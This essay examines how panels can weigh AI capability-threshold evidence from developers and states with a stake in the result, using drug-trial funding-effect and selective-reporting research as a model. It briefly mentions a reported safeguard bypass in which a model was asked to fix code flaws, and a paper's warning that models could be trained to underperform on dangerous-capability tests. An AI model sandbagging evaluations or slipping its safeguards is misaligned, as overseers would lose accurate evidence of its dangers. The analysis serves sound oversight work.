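# How to weigh AI capability evidence from developers and governments with a stake in the outcome

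## Who counts as an interested source, and which way does the interest push?

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in an AI model, such as skill at cyberattacks or at helping someone make a biological weapon, at which rules or restrictions begin to apply. Developers, the companies that build the models, write thresholds into their own safety policies. Governments can use them too, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) discusses thresholds as triggers for duties such as disclosure and outside assessment. People will eventually disagree about whether a particular model has crossed a threshold, and a court, panel or expert body (the adjudicator) will have to settle the question. Most of its evidence will come from interested sources, meaning developers or states that gain or lose by what the evidence shows. The adjudicator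 must then decide how much to discount each piece of evidence, that is, how much less weight to give it because of who supplied it.

An adjudicator that refused all interested evidence would have very little left. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 136 provisions on AI, of which 90 rely on self-assessment and only 30 allow an independent third party (some allow either). Waiting for better evidence is also risky. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm.

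### Thresholds, tests and the trouble with low scores

OpenAI's threshold for cyberattack capability is an example of a standard an adjudicator might have to apply. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says a model reaches "Critical", the top level in the company's safety policy, if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a broad goal. Two honest experts could look at the same results and disagree about how many systems count as "many" or how well defended a target must be to count as "hardened".

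A developer may also report that it cannot tell whether a model is below or above a threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, then an unreleased model. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded that Astra met the threshold. An adjudicator needs to distinguish the first statement, which is about the state of the evidence, from the second, which is about the model. Similarly, "we found no sign of the ability" is a much weaker statement than "the model lacks the ability".

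The usual evidence is a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do rather than what it usually does. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) is a government example. The institute had models attack a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Two Astra models broke in on every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. All of them ran with their cyber safeguards off, so the result is evidence of their ability but doesn't predict what a member of the public could get the released product to do.

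Scores depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and further training. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites a set of 89 computer-terminal tasks on which a single model passed from about 20% to about 80%, depending only on the harness, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. If a regulator had set a threshold of 50%, the choice of harness would have determined whether the model reached it.

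A little notation makes the consequence plain. Let *C* be the best performance the model could give on a test, and let *g* be the part of it that the testers failed to draw out. Leaving aside luck, leaked answers and marking errors, the score is

*S* = *C* − *g*, with *g* ≥ 0.

So *S* gives a lower bound on *C*, but no upper bound unless somebody can show that *g* is small. A low score can mean a weak model or a weak test, and the reader can't tell which from the score alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that, in risk assessment generally, the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst that could happen, so most evaluations tend to underestimate the risk. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) notes that refusals, CAPTCHAs and infrastructure failures can stop a model for reasons unrelated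 to the ability under test. A person watching a handful of runs can clear such obstacles by hand, but this is impractical across hundreds of tasks.

When a high score is misleading, it is usually because the model has already seen the questions. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that details of those flaws had leaked into the training data, so it also ran a new version built from 20 recently disclosed flaws. The adjudicator should ask whether the model really did the work when a score is high, and how hard anybody tried to get a higher score when it is low.

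### Who runs the test

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) places evaluations on a spectrum of independence. In first-party testing, the developer tests its own model. In second-party testing, a contractor tests it for the developer. In third-party testing, the tester is independent, meaning it has no commercial tie to the developer. Some evaluators are hard to classify. For example, in September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies with privileges like those of employees (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*).

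First-party evidence is the most plentiful because the developer has the model. Kalkar and colleagues say that developers largely control what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what becomes public. Developers often make the threshold decision too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's policy 25% for third-party replication of its evaluations because the policy provides for outside tests only where OpenAI deems them warranted. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting trade-off, in which companies have inside knowledge but lack credibility, while outsiders may be credible but often lack access.

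These labels describe a tester's relation to the developer but not its stake in the outcome. A government laboratory may count as a third party because it takes no money from any AI company, yet belong to a state that badly wants a particular answer. An adjudicator therefore has to ask about the stake separately.

### Which way the interest pushes

People often assume that a company will exaggerate what its product can do, and for ordinary scores they have reason to. Buyers can't easily judge a model themselves, so they rely on published scores, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) traces how the resulting purchases bring the developer revenue and the attention of funders. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the results Meta published for its Llama 4 models in 2025 "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different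 models for different tests.

Near a danger threshold the incentive can reverse, because a high score may cost money. An episode in June 2026 gives an idea of how much. Riegler and colleagues recount that a US export-control directive barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic disabled both for all customers to comply. Anthropic understood the trigger to be a report that someone had bypassed a model's safeguards by asking it to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws were fairly simple and that other public models could find them without a bypass. The government lifted the directive on 30 June, after its own testers judged the safeguards strong.

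In April, about two months before the directive, Anthropic announced a preview model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It was then arguing that its model was formidable, while in June it argued that a finding about its models was unremarkable. The two claims don't necessarily conflict, since they were about different things. The April claim also had outside support, because the UK institute found that the preview could complete a 32-step simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. But anyone who had concluded in the spring that Anthropic exaggerates its models' capabilities would have misjudged which way its interest pushed in June.

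States are harder to predict. A state will usually prefer low scores for its own companies' models, because low scores protect its industry and keep foreign inspectors away. The June directive is an exception, because a government acted against one of its own leading companies. A state may want a high score for a rival's model, because that brings restrictions on the rival, or a low score, if it doesn't want to admit that it is behind.

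| Source | What the claim is about | Likely push | Why |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Whether its model is over a threshold that brings restrictions | Low | "Above" can mean delay, costly safeguards or lost customers |
| Developer | How good its model is at work people pay for | High | Sales and investment |
| Developer | How well its safeguards hold | High | Strong safeguards are the argument for release |
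| Contractor whom the developer pays | Any of these | Towards the client's preferred answer | Hope of the next contract |
| State | Its own company's model | Usually low | Protects industry and avoids treaty duties; a security agency that wants more control may push the other way |
| State | A rival's model | High or low | High brings restrictions on the rival; low plays down the rival's lead |
| Outside team with no commercial tie | Any of these | No steady direction | Striking results attract attention; fear of losing access encourages mildness |

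The table gives starting guesses, but the adjudicator still has to work out which way the source's interest pushes for each claim. A workable method is to ask what happens to the source if the adjudicator believes the claim and what happens if the adjudicator doesn't.

OpenAI's statements about Astra show why a source's interest has to be judged claim by claim. On 1 September it said that Astra had reached the Critical level, and that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release and planned to limit access to its strongest cyber abilities. Courts often give extra weight to a statement that hurts the party making it, and this looks like one. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which came out with the model two days later, introduces Astra as "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed", and a reputation for capability attracts customers. OpenAI therefore had reasons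 both to play up and to play down Astra's capabilities, but it only had reason to make the safeguards look effective. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get round the cyber safeguards, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and the case for releasing the model depended on safeguards of that sort. Believing that OpenAI was candid about the danger is therefore no reason to trust the refusal rate.

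The date of a statement matters for the same reason. A report that a developer wrote to win customers, before anyone had raised the treaty, reflects different pressures from one it wrote for the adjudicator. When both pressures operate at once, the developer would probably prefer a result just below the threshold for restriction, because the system would still be impressive enough to sell.

### Leaning without lying

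None of this requires anybody to cheat, though deliberate distortion is possible. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) warns that a developer with a reason to look less dangerous could train its model to do badly on dangerous-capability tests. The paper doesn't accuse any company of having done this.

The more common problem is probably honest choices that lean one way. Testers have to decide how many attempts the model gets, which tools it has, when to stop, and whether to report the average run or the best one, and they can give good reasons for each choice. A team that would be relieved by a low score may stop improving its prompts once it gets one, whereas a team that expected a high score would look for a bug. Brundage and colleagues also describe a "structural conflict of interest" in which safety staff face pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early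 to keep a launch on schedule. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) offers a theoretical model of the same process, in which a firm has more incentive to shape a test when more depends on the score and when private parties can more easily influence the test's design. If the model is right, tests that were reasonably trustworthy when nothing depended on the results could become less so once a treaty attaches penalties to them.

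Results can also be skewed when the tester has no stake in them. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined thousands of papers that test language models and compared the models in them with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. The median paper's models trailed by 10.45 points on a common index of capability, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much later Claude Opus 4.5. Among full papers on models with a switchable reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether the mode was on. Gringras and Salahshoor say they aren't alleging bad faith, and they don't claim to know why researchers chose the models they did. Slow publication and lack of access are possible reasons. Someone who relied on those papers to judge what AI could do would tend to guess too low, even if no one intended that.

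An adjudicator can discount a source's evidence without finding that the source lied, as long as the source had room to choose and a reason to prefer one answer. Medical researchers have measured a similar bias, called the funding effect, in which studies paid for by a product's maker tend to favour the product. Whether the source lied still affects what the adjudicator does next. If the testers made honest choices and wrote them down, someone else can vary those choices and see how far the result moves. That check doesn't work on results that were invented or secretly altered.

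### A case to carry forward

Suppose that a treaty restricts AI models above a cyber threshold, in words much like OpenAI's definition of Critical. State B alleges that a model from a company in State A has crossed it. State A and the company deny this, and the dispute goes to a panel, which has four items in front of it:

- the developer's published report, which puts the model below the threshold;
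- a test by State A's government, also below;
- a report from a ministry in State B, which relies on private tests and puts the model above;
- a test by a small outside team with limited access to the model, also above.

No such treaty tribunal exists yet, and Kalkar and colleagues describe adjudication bodies as "nascent" even in ordinary AI product testing. Any rules for the tribunal therefore have to come from bodies that already weigh evidence of this kind.

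The developer faces restrictions if the panel finds against it, so it has an interest in a low estimate of the model's capability. State A probably does too, unless its security agencies have been looking for a reason to take control of the model. State B has brought the complaint against a rival and would gain from a high estimate. Each of the three has reported what suits it, but any of them could still be right, since the truth may happen to suit the source reporting it.

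Developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes. Limited access normally makes elicitation weaker and scores lower, so the outside team's high score counts in its favour, provided the test problems were new to the model and the team marked the answers properly. A small team may have had little means of checking either. The panel can't learn much by counting two reports against two, because interest alone could have produced three of the four.

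## What do drug trials show about who pays for the test?

The panel in the dispute between State A and State B needs to know how much a source's interest usually changes what it reports. AI has no long record on this, but medicine does, because drug companies pay for most drug trials. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) cites estimates that industry funds about 70% of trials and that a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average.

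Researchers usually look for a funding effect by collecting trials of a group of drugs, sorting them by who paid, and counting how often the trials in each set favour the product. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* notes that researchers often think of this as a medical study, with industry money as the treatment and the integrity of medical research as the outcome. The analogy is imperfect because nobody assigns funders to trials at random. Companies may test different drugs from the ones universities test, which could explain a gap in results even if funding did not bias the trials.

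### How large is the effect?

By 2003 researchers had published at least 30 studies of this kind. Eighteen comparisons from them, seven of which concerned cost-effectiveness, gave a pooled odds ratio of 4.05 for an outcome that favoured the sponsor. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, ran from 2.98 to 5.51. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If independent studies favoured a product half the time, this ratio would mean that company-funded studies favoured it about 80% of the time.

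Als-Nielsen and colleagues (2003), in *Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials*, looked at what 370 randomised trials recommended. The experimental drug was recommended as the treatment of choice in 16% of trials with non-profit funding and 51% of those with for-profit funding. Trials with mixed funding (35%) or unreported funding (30%) fell in between. After the researchers adjusted for the drug's measured benefit, its side effects, and factors such as sample size and the quality of the methods, the odds of a recommendation were still 5.3 times as high with for-profit funding as with non-profit funding, although the interval was wide (2.0 to 14.4). Trials that measured similar benefits could therefore reach different recommendations depending on who funded them.

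The largest synthesis is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017). Cochrane is an international network that publishes systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the studies on a question. This review covered 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials. It reports risk ratios, which divide how often something happens in one group by how often it happens in the other. The last column below uses invented starting figures to show what each ratio would mean in practice.

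| Company-funded studies compared with others | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Papers | What it would mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 | 64 in 100 instead of 50 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 | 67 in 100 instead of 50 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 | 75 in 100 instead of 90 |
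| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 | Too uncertain to say |

These ratios are much smaller than the odds ratios from 2003, partly because risk ratios and odds ratios are calculated differently. When an outcome is common, an odds ratio is further from 1 than a risk ratio from the same data. The unadjusted figures from Als-Nielsen and colleagues, 51% against 16%, give a risk ratio of 3.2 and an odds ratio of 5.5.

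The 1.27 compares how often studies come out in the product's favour, not how much better the product looks in each study. Nineteen papers did compare the size of the benefit, but they reported it in such different ways, and their results varied so much, that the reviewers couldn't pool them. The review therefore gives an adjudicator no basis for cutting a developer's score by 27%.

The effect also doesn't appear everywhere. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of surgical research, of which five found a link between industry funding and positive outcomes and six didn't. But the effect extends beyond medicine. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, describes an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. Among the studies that tested a drink on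 people, none of the 16 funded entirely by industry reported an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the other 19.

### How a sponsor can tilt a competent trial

The easiest way to bias a trial without falsifying anything is probably to compare the new drug with a weak treatment. The company that marketed the antifungal drug fluconazole, for instance, funded research comparing it with oral amphotericin B, which the body absorbs poorly. A company can also avoid testing its drug against competitors' drugs. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug.

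Sponsors can also influence a trial's result through the choice of dose. In one set of manufacturer-funded trials of anti-inflammatory painkillers, when the doses of the two drugs weren't equivalent, the sponsor's drug usually had the higher one. Arguments about dose can be hard to settle, because each side may have a point. Oostrom recounts one about St John's wort, a herbal supplement. In 1996 an analysis without company sponsorship concluded that the herb worked better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, later backed a trial that found it ineffective for major depression. The trial's researchers criticised the earlier work for using inadequate doses of the standard antidepressant. Critics replied that the Pfizer-backed trial had enrolled seriously depressed patients, whom even the herb's strongest advocates didn't expect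 it to help.

Trials usually measure several outcomes, and somebody chooses which of them go into the paper. Lisa Bero, a health researcher at the University of Sydney and one of the Cochrane review's authors, describes a comparison in *Taming the Beast* between what companies had told the US drug regulator about 33 new drugs and what later appeared in journals. Of 179 primary outcomes, the ones a trial mainly exists to measure, 41 appeared in no paper. The papers included 15 additional outcomes that favoured the drug.

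Stopping a trial early can make a drug look better than it is, because results fluctuate as patients join and a sponsor can stop when they happen to be favorable. A short trial may also end before slow harms appear. There is less evidence that sponsors do this. Oostrom cites interviews in which people who run trials named premature stopping as one way that conflicts of interest can operate, but these accounts don't show how common it is.

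The standard example of favourable wording is VIGOR, a trial that Merck funded to compare its painkiller Vioxx with an older one, naproxen. *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source* (Sterne, 2013) describes the case. Vioxx was easier on the gut, but patients who took it had about five times the rate of heart attacks of those who took naproxen (95% interval 1.7 to 14.5). The published paper presented this as consistent with a theory that naproxen protects the heart. In May 2001 Merck issued a press release reconfirming Vioxx's "favourable cardiovascular safety". It withdrew the drug in September 2004, four years after the heart attack figure was published, by which time an estimated 80 million people had taken it.

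Bero's figures suggest that the problem extends beyond one case. They cover 124 meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier trials) of drugs for high blood pressure. Meta-analyses with financial ties to a single drug company were no more likely than others to report favourable results (odds ratio 0.99), but their odds of reaching a favourable conclusion were about five times as high (odds ratio 5.11, interval 1.54 to 16.92).

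### Why the quality checks don't find it

Company-funded drug trials are, on the whole, no sloppier than other trials. The Cochrane reviewers compared the two groups on the standard checks and found no difference in whether researchers allocated patients at random, whether anyone could foresee the next allocation, how many patients dropped out, or whether outcomes were missing from the report. Company-funded trials did better (risk ratio 1.25) on blinding, which means keeping patients and staff from knowing who gets which drug. The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard checks can't explain.

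I don't think this is quite as mysterious as it sounds.

 

Most of the checks concern internal validity, meaning whether a trial's result is correct for the comparison it made. A trial can randomise and blind its patients perfectly but give the rival drug at too low a dose, and its result will still be accurate for that dose. *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* (Lundh and Hróbjartsson, 2019) quotes the 2011 edition of Cochrane's handbook, which told reviewers to handle a very low comparator dose outside the bias assessment for this reason. The checks also miss favourable wording, because they apply to a trial's results and not to what its authors say about them.

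Some of the checks may also work badly. Sterne says that many reviewers mark selective reporting as "unclear" and that their judgements have low reliability. The finding of no difference in selective reporting is therefore weak evidence that company-funded trials report their outcomes as fully as others do.

### Do companies simply back better drugs?

A competent drug company will spend its trial budget on drugs that are likely to work, and this alone would produce a gap between the results of company-funded trials and other trials. Oostrom tested this explanation by comparing trials of the same pair of drugs under different funders. For example, Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and paid for 14 trials against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, and in one of the three that had other funding.

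Trials of paroxetine, another antidepressant, show how the calculation works. When its maker was involved, an average of 47% of patients responded to paroxetine and 31% to the placebo, a difference of 16 percentage points. Without the maker, the figures were 25% and 23%, a difference of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for this pair is the gap between the two differences:

(47 − 31) − (25 − 23) = 14 percentage points.

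Oostrom extended this to 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics with a regression, which in simplified form is

*y* = *α* + *β* × *Sponsor* + *G* + controls + error.

Here *y* is how well a drug did in a trial, usually relative to the placebo or the least effective treatment. *Sponsor* is 1 if the drug's maker or marketer was involved and 0 if not. *G* is a separate baseline for each drug in each pairing, so it accounts for how good the drug is and what it was tested against. *β* then measures how *y* changes when only the funding changes. The estimate was 0.17 standard deviations, compared with an average of 0.35, so a drug looked about 49% more effective when its maker or marketer was involved.

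The innocent explanation is partly right, because companies did fund more effective drugs and test them against weaker alternatives. Simple comparisons therefore mix the effect of funding with these differences, but the effect remains when the drug and the alternative are both held fixed. Companies also tend to run their trials earlier in a drug's life, when its results may look better by chance, but allowing for the time since approval lowered the estimate only to 0.14. Adjusting for dose, trial length, enrolment and the patients' characteristics left it at 0.16. Oostrom attributes most of the effect to companies not publishing disappointing trials, though design choices missing from the data could explain some of it.

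This result comes mainly from antidepressants, and the estimate for antipsychotics alone was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Only 54 of the 509 trials had no sponsored drug, so the independent group in the comparison is small.

Oostrom found an effect of 39% when comparing company-funded trials with unsponsored ones, and 83% when comparing companies with different stakes in the same pair of drugs. It makes sense that the second effect is larger, because rival companies are biased in opposite directions and the gap between them includes both biases. State A and State B are in a similar position, so their disagreement probably overstates how far either is from the truth. But the panel can't just take the midpoint, because the two may not be equally biased.

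### Should the funder count against the evidence?

Cochrane's reviewers rate each trial's risk of bias as low, unclear or high under several headings, and they have argued for years about whether funding should be one of them. According to *Reporting of conflicts of interest from drug trials in Cochrane reviews*, the 2008 handbook let reviewers consider sponsorship in these ratings, but the 2011 edition instructed them to record it elsewhere.

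Bero argued that funding should be a standard heading because company funding goes with a systematic lean in published results, which is what bias means, and the existing headings don't capture it. Leaving it out would make sense only if reviewers could identify and measure every way a sponsor affects a study, which Bero thought unrealistic. Bero also pointed out that funding can matter when every study on a question comes from industry, leaving no independent study for comparison. In 2017, Bero was still objecting that no standard tool included industry sponsorship as a risk of bias (Medical Xpress, 2017).

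Jonathan Sterne, a medical statistician, replied that reviewers should look for faults directly. Sterne saw little evidence that company-funded trials had worse methods or more fraud, and noted that skilled professionals usually run them to detailed written procedures. In Sterne's view, the main problems were selective reporting, missing studies and the choice of comparator. Marking down each published trial would misplace the blame, because if a company publishes only the trials with favourable results, each one may be sound and the bias enters when somebody pools them. Sterne did want reviewers to display conflicts of interest and to treat them as a reason to search harder for missing results and examine the comparator closely.

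Which side is right depends on how much the reader can see. If a reviewer could see every relevant choice a sponsor made, knowing who paid would add nothing, because any influence would already show up in those choices. A reviewer with only the published report can't see most of them, so the funder's name is useful information about what might be hidden. Oostrom's results partly support both sides. The largest identifiable cause was missing trials, which is where Sterne said to look, but a reader with only the published trials could not have detected it.

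Counting funding directly against a trial also has a practical problem, because a rule that gives nearly all the available evidence the same bad mark doesn't help anyone tell the stronger trials from the weaker ones. Lundh and Hróbjartsson compare two reviews. One found that industry funding made no substantial difference in its analyses, although it had few independent trials to compare, and rated the certainty of much of its evidence as moderate. The other rated all 131 of its trials at high risk of bias and called the quality of its evidence very low.

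Later tools mostly followed Sterne on the ratings while making more room for Bero's concern. Cochrane's revised bias tool sorts bias by mechanism, such as missing data or selection of the reported result, and has no heading for funding. A separate tool, TACIT, covers conflicts of interest. In *Development of a Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*, Lundh, Boutron and colleagues explain that users judge whether there is "notable concern" about the funder, the main academic researchers and the trial as a whole. Users also record whether they had enough information to judge. They can then repeat the analysis without the trials that raised concern to see whether the answer changes. By February 2026 Cochrane was teaching the method in a session called *How to address conflicts of interests in systematic reviews using TACIT*.

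An adjudicator could use this procedure, but the last step needs enough evidence from sources with no stake in the outcome. If the panel set aside the three reports in its case that came from interested parties, it would have only one small team's test.

### What carries over to AI tests

The methods used to bias drug trials apply fairly well to AI capability tests, although a developer that hopes to stay below a threshold would use them to make its product look weaker.

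| Choice | A drug maker that wants a strong result | A developer that wants a low score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparator | Picks a weak rival | In a test of how much the model helps novices, gives the novices without it excellent tools |
| Dose | Gives its own drug the higher dose | Gives the model few attempts and basic tools |
| Outcome | Features the measures that went well | Counts only complete attacks and omits partial progress |
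| Stopping | Ends the trial during a good spell | Stops improving the prompts after a reassuring score |
| Wording | Presents a heart risk as a rival's benefit | Turns "we found no sign of the ability" into "the model lacks it" |

The drug evidence is also a reason not to treat competence as a sign of neutrality. A developer may document its tests carefully, use good statistics and employ excellent staff, and still have chosen a test that its model was likely to fail. The panel should therefore examine the choices in the table even when the work looks professional. It should also read the developer's data before its conclusions, since the conclusions of sponsored medical studies have often been more favorable than their results.

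The numbers from drug trials don't transfer to AI. Oostrom could compare funders because a molecule stays the same for decades and many teams test it in similar ways. Developers replace their models within months, and an outside team may get a version with different safeguards or tools from the one the developer tested. The funding effect is also well measured only for claims about how good a product is, while a dispute over a threshold is about how dangerous a model is. The closest medical equivalent to "our model isn't dangerous" is a claim about harms, for which the Cochrane review had four papers and an interval that ran from a sizeable effect in one direction to a large one in the other.

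A drug maker wants its drug to look both effective and safe, so researchers can pool all the sponsored trials and check whether the results favour the product. An AI developer's interest varies from claim to claim, because it may want its model to look more capable in one report and less capable in another. Suppose five of its reports overstate the model's capability by ten points and five understate it by ten. A study that pooled all ten would find an average error of zero and might declare the developer unbiased, even though every report was off by ten points. Anyone who measures a funding effect in AI therefore has to sort the reports by the direction of the developer's interest before combining the results.

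## How can true results add up to a false picture?

Oostrom traced most of the sponsorship effect in psychiatric drug trials to disappointing results that companies didn't publish. This is selective reporting, which means publishing some results or analyses and withholding others according to what they show. If a company runs two trials of a drug and publishes only the one that finds a benefit, the paper can be accurate in every line and still lead doctors to overestimate the drug.

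A sponsor can select results at several points. It can leave a whole study unpublished. If it does publish, it can replace the main measure named in the plan with a secondary one that went well. It can leave out the subgroups of patients who did badly, or base its conclusion on one that did well. Where a test is easy to repeat, as many AI tests are, it can also run many versions and report only one. A reader who sees only the published work usually can't detect any of this. Measuring it requires a list of every study that took place.

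### What the US regulator had on file

Such a list exists for antidepressants. A company seeking US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval for a drug must register every trial it intends to rely on and set out the methods beforehand. It must then submit the results from those methods along with the raw data, which the agency's statisticians use to check the analysis. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched medical journals for each trial.

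| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with it | Published as positive despite it | Not published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read all the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently positive. The FDA judged only 51% of all the trials, published and unpublished, to be positive. In the 11 papers that contradicted the FDA, the drug had failed on the main outcome named in the trial plan. Nine of those papers omitted that outcome, and the other two gave more prominence to a more favorable result.

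The missing failures also made the drugs look stronger. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's advantage over a placebo in standard deviations, which lets researchers combine trials that use different rating scales. The average was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of 32%. For individual drugs, the increase ranged from 11% to 69%. In the FDA's data for the published trials alone, the average was 0.37. The unpublished trials therefore account for roughly 0.06 of the 0.10 gap, and the way the published ones were written up accounts for the rest.

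The drugs did beat the placebo on average, even in the full data, but the journals were misleading about how much. This kind of error matters a great deal to a treaty panel because a threshold dispute is about amounts, and an error of a third could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

Turner and colleagues couldn't determine whether companies had held papers back, journals had turned them down, or both. The panel would need to know this before blaming anyone, but it could correct the estimate without knowing, because the full set of results gives the same average no matter who kept some of them from being published.

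### How the failures disappeared

de Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, added 31 trials of newer drugs to the original 74 and followed the failures through each stage. The FDA had judged 52 of the 105 trials negative or questionable, and 25 of these reached publication. Ten of the 25 turned into positive papers because the text omitted the bad outcomes or swapped the main outcome for another. That left 15 papers that reported the failure in their results, but five of those had abstracts concluding that the drug worked, five had milder spin, and one had no abstract and a discussion that found a "trend for efficacy". Only four of the 77 published trials told the reader plainly that the drug had not done better than the placebo.

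Researchers can use subgroups for this last kind of spin. They can write that a treatment was effective in patients who had not had therapy before, instead of writing that it failed. The statement may be correct, but if they check enough subgroups, the treatment is likely to look effective in one of them by chance.

A company can also publish a failed trial in a form that hides the failure. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* covers the same 74 antidepressant trials and reports that 41.1% of those without positive results appeared only in papers that combined several trials, whereas 96.3% of the positive trials had a paper to themselves. Most of the combined papers were about something other than whether the drug beat the placebo. Two trials of the antidepressant duloxetine appeared in 44 and 36 such papers. An adjudicator who counted papers would have counted the same patients dozens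 of times, so adjudicators should count the underlying tests.

Selective reporting also happens outside antidepressant research. *Reporting bias in medical research* collected examples from 40 medical conditions and about 50 treatments, though a collection of examples can't show how common the practice is. It can also happen without a company that has something to sell. De Vries and colleagues cite a study of 55 psychotherapy trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health, in which the 13 trials that were never published had found much smaller benefits than the rest. The small outside team in the dispute between State A and State B could have done the same thing, since a team that finds nothing alarming may not bother to write it up.

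The situation has improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The FDA judged 15 of them positive, and the companies published all 15 as positive. Of the 15 failures, seven (47%) were published as failures, compared with 11% for the older drugs by the same researchers' count. The inflation in the drugs' apparent benefit fell from 0.10 for the older drugs to 0.05 for the newer ones, and the two newest drugs showed no reporting bias. When the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the inflation vanished. This last result is less reassuring because the FDA approves doses that did well in trials, and nobody has much reason to hide those results.

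Six of the newer failed trials were never published, and two more were published in a misleading form. Both tested desvenlafaxine, and neither found a significant benefit. The published paper combined them and changed how it handled patients who dropped out, after which the combined result was significant. When Turner and colleagues combined the same trials using the planned method, the result was not significant. The paper did report each trial's nonsignificant result, starting on the fifth page of its results section.

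The improvement followed new rules that required companies to register trials in advance. The researchers think the rules played a major part, although lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants may also have helped.

### The best and worst of ten

Drug trials are too slow and expensive for a company to run many, but a developer can often retest a model the same afternoon with different prompts or tools. Choosing one run among many therefore matters more in AI than in medicine, and the size of its effect can be calculated.

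Suppose that a developer has ten equally good test set-ups. Each gives the model's true score plus some random error, and the errors are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. On average the set-ups are right. But the highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the lowest lies the same distance below. So

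expected best = true score + 1.54 × 3 = true score + 4.6 points

expected worst = true score − 1.54 × 3 = true score − 4.6 points.

A developer that wanted to advertise the model's ability would report the higher score, while one that wanted to deny that the model was dangerous would report the lower. The two scores would typically differ by about nine points, though both would come from real runs of a sound test.

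This is enough to decide a close case. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the model's true score is 52%. Each set-up has about a 25% chance of producing a score below 50%, so a developer that runs all ten has about a 95% chance of getting at least one "below threshold" result it could publish. If it reported the average of the ten instead, the random error would shrink to about one point.

| Set-ups tried | Expected gap between the true score and the most extreme one |
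| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 4.6 points |
| 50 | 6.7 points |

The gap grows quickly at first and then slowly, taking about a thousand set-ups to reach ten points. If the developer's score in the treaty case were 30 points below the outside team's, and the random error really were about 3 points, luck could not explain the difference, however many runs the developer had thrown away. The two teams must have tested the model differently or tested different versions of it.

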